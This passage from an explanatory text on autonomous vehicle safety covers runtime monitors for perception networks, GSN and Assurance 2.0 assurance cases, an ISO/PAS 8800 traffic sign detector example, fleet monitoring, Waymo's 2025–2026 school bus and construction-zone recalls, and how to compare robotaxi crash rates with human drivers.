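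The rate of false alarms limits which responses a monitor can trigger. Suppose 1,000 driverless cars each drive ten hours a day, and the monitor stops a car needlessly once in 100 hours, which makes 100 needless stops a day. If one such stop in 10,000 injures somebody, the monitor causes an injury every 100 days and must prevent injuries more often than that to be worth having. A monitor that raises an alarm in half of all good frames could never be used to stop the car, but it might still be good enough to lengthen the following distance a little, which does no harm when the alarm is false.

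### Validating the monitor

A monitor detects errors using a model of what errors look like, and it has its own false positives and false negatives. Suppose a pedestrian detector makes a dangerous error in 1 of 1,000 encounters and the monitor misses 5% of the errors in a test. Together they would let through a dangerous error in 1 of 20,000 encounters. If the test contained mostly easy errors and the monitor misses half of the dangerous ones on the road, the rate is 1 in 2,000. The monitor's miss rate has to be measured on the errors that this particular detector makes in traffic, because it can't be inferred from how well the monitor recognises images of house numbers or artificial fog.

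The team also has to show that the alarm comes early enough and that the response is safe in the situations where alarms occur. If a monitor works mainly in fog, for example, the team has to show that the car can stop safely in fog. Because tiny changes in a network's weights can change how well a monitor works, the team has to repeat these tests whenever it retrains the detector.

A monitor's miss rate is the hardest figure to establish because real errors are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 5% of dangerous errors requires it to catch 59 out of 59. If the detector makes such an error once in 100,000 km, collecting 59 of them takes almost 6 million km of driving. A simulator can produce them much sooner, but only the kinds of error it can reproduce.

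## The assurance case and its correction after release

Scenario searches, road tests and monitors each produce evidence about one part of the problem. An assurance case combines that evidence into an argument that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 both require one. Writing the argument down lets others see which assumptions each conclusion depends on. Once the cars are in service, some of those assumptions turn out to be wrong, and the manufacturer has to correct both the software and the argument.

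### Claims, strategies and evidence

Engineers often draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The table lists the elements of GSN, with examples from a made-up case for the radar brake.

| Element | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that needs support | False braking happens at most once per million km |
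| Context | What the claim covers | The ODD and the definition of false braking |
| Strategy | How the claim splits into smaller ones | Separate known triggers from unknown ones |
| Sub-goals | The smaller claims | Each group causes at most 0.5 events per million km |
| Solution | Evidence | Track tests and litter counts for known triggers; 7.4 million km of driving without an event of unknown cause |
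| Assumption | Something accepted without proof | The test routes resemble customers' roads |
| Justification | Why the strategy is sound | Every trigger is either known or unknown, so the two limits add up to the total |

The distance of 7.4 million km comes from the formula for road tests, −ln(0.025)/0.5 = 7.4. If the evidence on known triggers also has 97.5% confidence, the main claim has at least 95%. A critic can question each element separately. For example, if all the test routes were in a dry country, the assumption fails for a rainy one, and the test distance no longer supports the claim there.

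### Arguments for camera detectors

Safety engineers began to work out such arguments for learned components in 2017, starting with a neural network that detects objects in camera images. Their main claim was that the detector's functional insufficiencies leave an acceptable residual risk. The context was a set of performance requirements: how far away the network must detect a person, how accurately it must locate them, and how often it may err in either direction. They split the claim by the possible causes of an insufficiency, which gave five sub-goals:

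- The training data reflect the environment, including rare but critical situations.
- The network still works when the environment changes, for instance because people behave differently around driverless cars.
- It behaves consistently in similar critical situations.
- It works on the car's computer as it did on the computers used for training.
- It tolerates changes to the rest of the car, such as a new lens or a different camera height.

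Supporting all five sub-goals is not enough to establish the main claim, which also requires a complete list of causes and an estimate of the risk remaining from each. If each cause still leads to one missed pedestrian per million encounters, the total is five per million, which may be too many even though each sub-goal looks acceptable.

A pedestrian detection case followed in 2018. It was built around three gaps between what people want from the detector and what they get:

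| Gap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The requirements and samples leave some answers open | Nothing determines whether a person on a scooter is a pedestrian |
| Semantic gap | The written requirements do not capture what society and the law expect | "Do not endanger pedestrians" becomes a detection rate that ignores who the detector misses |
| Deductive gap | An assumption used to derive the requirements is false | People cross only at crosswalks |

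Spanfelner and colleagues raised the problem of the deductive gap in 2012. Including this gap in the assurance argument forces the team to list the assumptions behind each requirement. ISO 26262 verification takes these assumptions for granted.

By 2022 the argument had become more quantitative. Each requirement was written as a contract in which the detector guarantees a certain performance as long as certain assumptions hold, such as a minimum quality of camera image. The evidence fell into four groups: measured failure rates, specific weaknesses such as brittleness, the effect of measures taken during development, and the effect of monitors used during driving. Measured failure rates would be enough if a team could run sufficient tests. It usually cannot, so the other three groups have to justify extending the results to untested inputs.

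An example from this work shows how the second group can help. Engineers plotted how well a network detected each pedestrian against the pedestrian's size in the image. The network detected some large pedestrians badly, even though they should be easy to detect, and several of them were people on bicycles. But the plot does not show how often a car would hit a cyclist, so the argument still needs a failure rate and a decision about what rate is acceptable.

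### A traffic sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

Hawkins (2025) works through such an argument in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, the British standards body. The component finds traffic signs in video from a car driving in the UK, and the example focuses on stop signs.

The vehicle's safety analysis limits how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, although Hawkins does not give the figure. The engineers derive three requirements from this limit, the frame rate and the braking distance. The component must detect a stop sign in the correct place in 95% of frames when the car is within 80 metres of it, must rarely report a sign that is not there, and must locate signs to within 1.2 metres.

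The requirement on false detections is ambiguous. It forbids the component to detect a non-existent sign "with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that at least 99% of frames must be free of false detections, or that the network must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence. On the first reading, a component that processes ten frames a second could still produce 360 false detections an hour.

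The engineers then translate all three requirements into one for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines misses, false detections and how well the predicted boxes fit. Hawkins notes that the team must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies the original requirements. This is hard to do because a network with very few false detections could reach 0.90 while missing too many signs.

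The network must also reach 0.90 across a range of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. This leads to data requirements that cover the same four qualities as SMIRK's. The last column of the table lists doubts that the checks do not resolve.

| Data requirement | What the team did | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent what the car's camera records | Used a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution | The camera may sit at another height or angle |
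| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Took images from Germany and removed signs that the UK does not use | British signs missing from Germany are still missing, and British traffic drives on the left |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained the labellers and checked random samples | A small sample can miss a consistent mistake |
| Every UK sign has the same number of examples | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and removed surplus speed limits | The network cannot distinguish the merged signs |
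| Every viable combination of conditions appears | Added artificial fog, rain and glare | Artificial weather may differ from real weather |

The final requirement is hard to meet in full. The listed levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for each of the 43 sign classes would take about 74,000 images, and the German collection has about 52,000. Excluding impossible combinations reduces the number needed, but one image per combination would still give little information about the error rate.

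The team started from a network that had been used in an autonomous truck, trained many versions and chose the one with the best balance between misses and false detections. People who had not developed the network then assembled separate verification data, with extra images of extreme conditions and of combinations that human drivers find hard. The chosen network's score stayed above 0.90 until artificial haze reached 0.5 on the scale used.

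Hawkins wants this test to help show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. To show this, the team would have to convert 0.5 into metres of visibility and find out how well people spot the signs at that visibility. If the network does worse, Hawkins suggests that the manufacturer could restrict the car to driving in fog no thicker than a certain level.

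The completed argument has five parts, which Hawkins adds as the work proceeds: suitable requirements for the component, suitable requirements for the network, adequate data, sound development and successful independent verification. Together they support the claim that the component meets its safety requirements. Each part can be inspected, which is an advantage over an unexplained accuracy score. The use case goes through the process only once, but Hawkins expects a full project to return to earlier steps repeatedly.

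### Recording reasons for doubt

Chen reports the criticism that GSN shows how an argument is structured but offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough, so a team could complete the diagram and still not know how much to believe the main claim. Some teams also draw the diagram after making their decisions, to document them. Chen adds that the same objections apply to other notations, so switching to one of them would not help.

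If the main claim depends on ten sub-claims and the team is 95% confident in each, its confidence that all ten are true could be as low as 50%. It is about 60% if the doubts are independent, and 95% only if all ten sub-claims would fail together. A diagram of the argument would show the same ten well-supported boxes in each case.

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 to deal with this. Its main addition is the defeater, a recorded reason why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. The team has to refute each defeater with evidence, change the system, or openly accept the doubt as a residual risk. For the sign detector, one defeater would be that the network learned to look for signs on the right-hand side of the road. The team could answer it by testing on British images.

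Assurance 2.0 also draws on confirmation theory, which holds that a test result supports a claim only if the result would be less likely if the claim were false. Suppose a detector that works in Britain has a 95% chance of passing a test on German images, and one that doesn't has a 90% chance. A team that is 50% confident that its detector works in Britain should be only 51% confident after it passes. If the test instead uses British images, and the chance of passing is still 95% for a detector that works but only 10% for one that doesn't, a pass should raise the team's confidence to 90%. A GSN diagram would show both tests in the same place despite this difference in support.

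Each step in the argument must be one of five kinds, which Chen describes and the sign detector can illustrate:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a claim concrete | "The car notices stop signs" becomes "it detects them in 95% of frames within 80 metres" |
| Substitute another claim | "Works in fog" becomes "works on images with artificial haze" |
| Decompose a claim | Separate misses, false detections and position errors |
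| Calculate | Turn a limit per 1,000 miles into a limit per sign |
| Incorporate evidence | Connect the claim about haze to a test report |

A side claim has to justify the step. For example, substituting haze for fog needs the side claim that if a network copes with artificial haze, it also copes with fog. Somebody should check this claim, because Ghalan and colleagues' first version of artificial fog looked reasonable but disturbed the steering far more than the simulator's own fog did.

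This is a good answer to the objection that teams collect only favourable evidence, but a weaker one to the demand for a measured level of confidence. Chen accepts that Assurance 2.0 is still limited in measuring confidence, managing residual doubts and avoiding confirmation bias. The team also has to think of a defeater before it can record one. To help with this, Chen proposes a template for examining each stage of development under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. The heading "people" might prompt a team to ask whether a remote assistant could misread a scene. But nobody can show that the six headings cover everything, so some defeaters will appear only on the road.

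### Monitoring the fleet

Field monitoring starts with indicators, which are events that are clearly linked to harm and happen often enough to track. Crashes are too rare to reveal a new problem quickly. Better indicators for a driverless car include traffic violations, near misses and requests for remote help. Each indicator should be tied to a claim in the assurance case, with a threshold at which the team stops relying on that claim.

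Suppose a fleet normally passes two stopped school buses a week, and the team investigates any week with six or more. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once every 60 weeks. If a new release triples the rate, the team has a 55% chance of noticing in the first week and an 80% chance by the end of the second.

The team then reconstructs the incidents, looks for a shared cause and finds the claim that was wrong. It changes the software or restricts where the cars drive. It has to validate the change before relying on the claim again, and old test results only partly carry over. To show with 95% confidence that the cars now pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each meet one such bus a week would have that many encounters in a week, while a test fleet would take far longer.

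Fleet data include only detected failures. A car that does not recognise a school bus will not record that it passed one. Manufacturers therefore also need outside reports, such as police citations and video from the buses.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's December 2025 recall, over cars that drove on too soon at stopped school buses, is a detailed public example of this process. According to Waymo, the software had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After this change, the software could treat a waiting car as blocking the bus and make it drive on.

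| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it; Waymo's monitoring finds this first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a correction outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 driving systems |

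Through monitoring, Waymo noticed a rising rate of such events and traced it to a cause, but eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last update, and the police issued 12 related citations. NHTSA opened its investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), because of media reports. In late November, Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked whether Waymo planned a recall and whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the school district in Austin, Texas, had requested.

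The incidents continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), it then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

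This incident had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. The car was already behaving safely until a human mistake led it to act unsafely. An assurance case that relies on remote assistance needs an error rate for the assistants, just as it needs one for a monitor. It should also address whether a single wrong answer can make a car that is waiting for children proceed.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had fixed the problem. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

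Neither fact shows whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the corrected software for a year, so most incidents could have occurred after the correction even if the rate had dropped. The absence of citations is also limited evidence, because schools close in summer and a car is cited only if someone catches the violation. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period and how many of those they passed.

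### Closed lanes, a hidden officer and smoke

Waymo needed two recalls to address its next problem, cars entering freeway construction zones. On two days in April 2026, six cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this behaviour to a failure to recognise the construction zone, an inappropriate priority on avoiding other hazards, or both.

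On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 driving systems. The update improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and give remote assistants more ways to help. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

The 13 incidents happened on only three days. Cars with the same software met the same closure and made the same mistake, so the incidents were not independent of each other, although the usual calculation for road tests requires them to be. A fleet can drive for a long time without an incident of this kind and then have seven in a day.

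The problem came back in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, and within days three more cars entered lanes closed off by cones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

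Waymo stopped freeway driving across the US and filed a new recall on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on the remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from these events. The recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

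A second recall filed that day followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed a police officer who was directing traffic, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed the update for this problem on 6 November. The incident resembles the 2023 Cruise crash, in which the car also lost sight of something it still needed to account for.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued a software recall in July 2026 because smoke could confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke*). Even a careful list of conditions can omit one such as smoke. The BSI use case covers four levels of fog and four of rain, but not smoke.

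None of these sources establishes that a learned component was at fault. But the incidents show which claims an assurance case would have needed to support before release, and which doubts it could have included.

| Recall | Claim that did not hold | Doubt to record before release |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | A new release leaves earlier safe behaviour intact | Could new predictions activate an old rule at the wrong time? |
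| Closed lanes, June | The car recognises a closure and gives it enough weight | Could avoiding another hazard lead the car between the cones? |
| Closed lanes, November | The earlier corrections are sufficient | How many different closures has the new software handled? |
| Manual traffic control | The car responds properly to an officer's commands | What does the car do when it can no longer see the officer? |
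| Smoke | The car can handle smoke | Does the list of conditions include smoke? |

These doubts are much easier to write down in hindsight. The second closed-lane recall is therefore the most troubling, because by then Waymo knew about the hazard, had changed the software and had judged the cars ready to return to freeways. Waymo needed separate evidence for that judgment, from closures that differed from those in Phoenix and the Bay Area.

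### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Waymo maintains that its cars are much safer overall than human drivers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that, when announcing the school bus recall, the company claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. That would be a large benefit, but the reliability of the ratio depends on how many crashes were used to calculate it.

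Suppose human drivers would have had 60 such crashes over the same distance and the driverless cars had five. The ratio is 12, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 37. If the figures were 12 crashes and one, the ratio would be the same, but the interval would run from about 2 to over 400. Both results favour the driverless cars, though only the first shows a large advantage. These intervals treat the human rate as exactly known, which it is not.

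The choice of benchmark also affects the comparison, because human drivers use different roads at different times from a driverless fleet, and a fleet that withdraws from freeways changes its own mix of roads. Police records omit many minor human crashes, while a company can record every contact its cars make, so comparing all crashes makes the driverless cars look worse. Comparing only injury crashes reduces this problem.

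The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, often in older cars. It is the right benchmark for estimating what happens if robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but a sober driver in a new car with emergency braking is a stricter one. A rate collected over several years combines many software releases, so it may be weak evidence about the release now on the road.

A fleet can keep repeating the same failure even when its crash rate is reliably known. Suppose 3,000 cars each drive 300 km a day, and human drivers have one injury crash per million km. If the fleet's rate is one-fifth of that, it has an injury crash every five or six days. Suppose each car also meets a stopped school bus every 2,000 km and illegally passes one in 100. The fleet illegally passes four or five buses a day. If one in 10,000 of these violations injures a child, that happens about once in six years,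 during which the fleet has about 400 other injury crashes.

Fixing the school bus problem would therefore change the overall crash rate by only about 0.25%. But if human drivers passed only one stopped bus in 1,000, the fleet would fail ten times as often as they do at a task that children's safety depends on. ISO 21448's separate condition on known scenarios is meant for such cases.

Twelve violations without a collision are not much reassurance either, because the probability that such a violation causes a collision could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The true figure is probably far lower, since human drivers also pass school buses and rarely hit a child. In the Austin incident of January 2026, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on the recall.

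One update can correct a whole fleet, which is impossible with human drivers. To check whether the update worked, the manufacturer has to count failures per encounter with a school bus or lane closure, because crashes per mile will hardly change.
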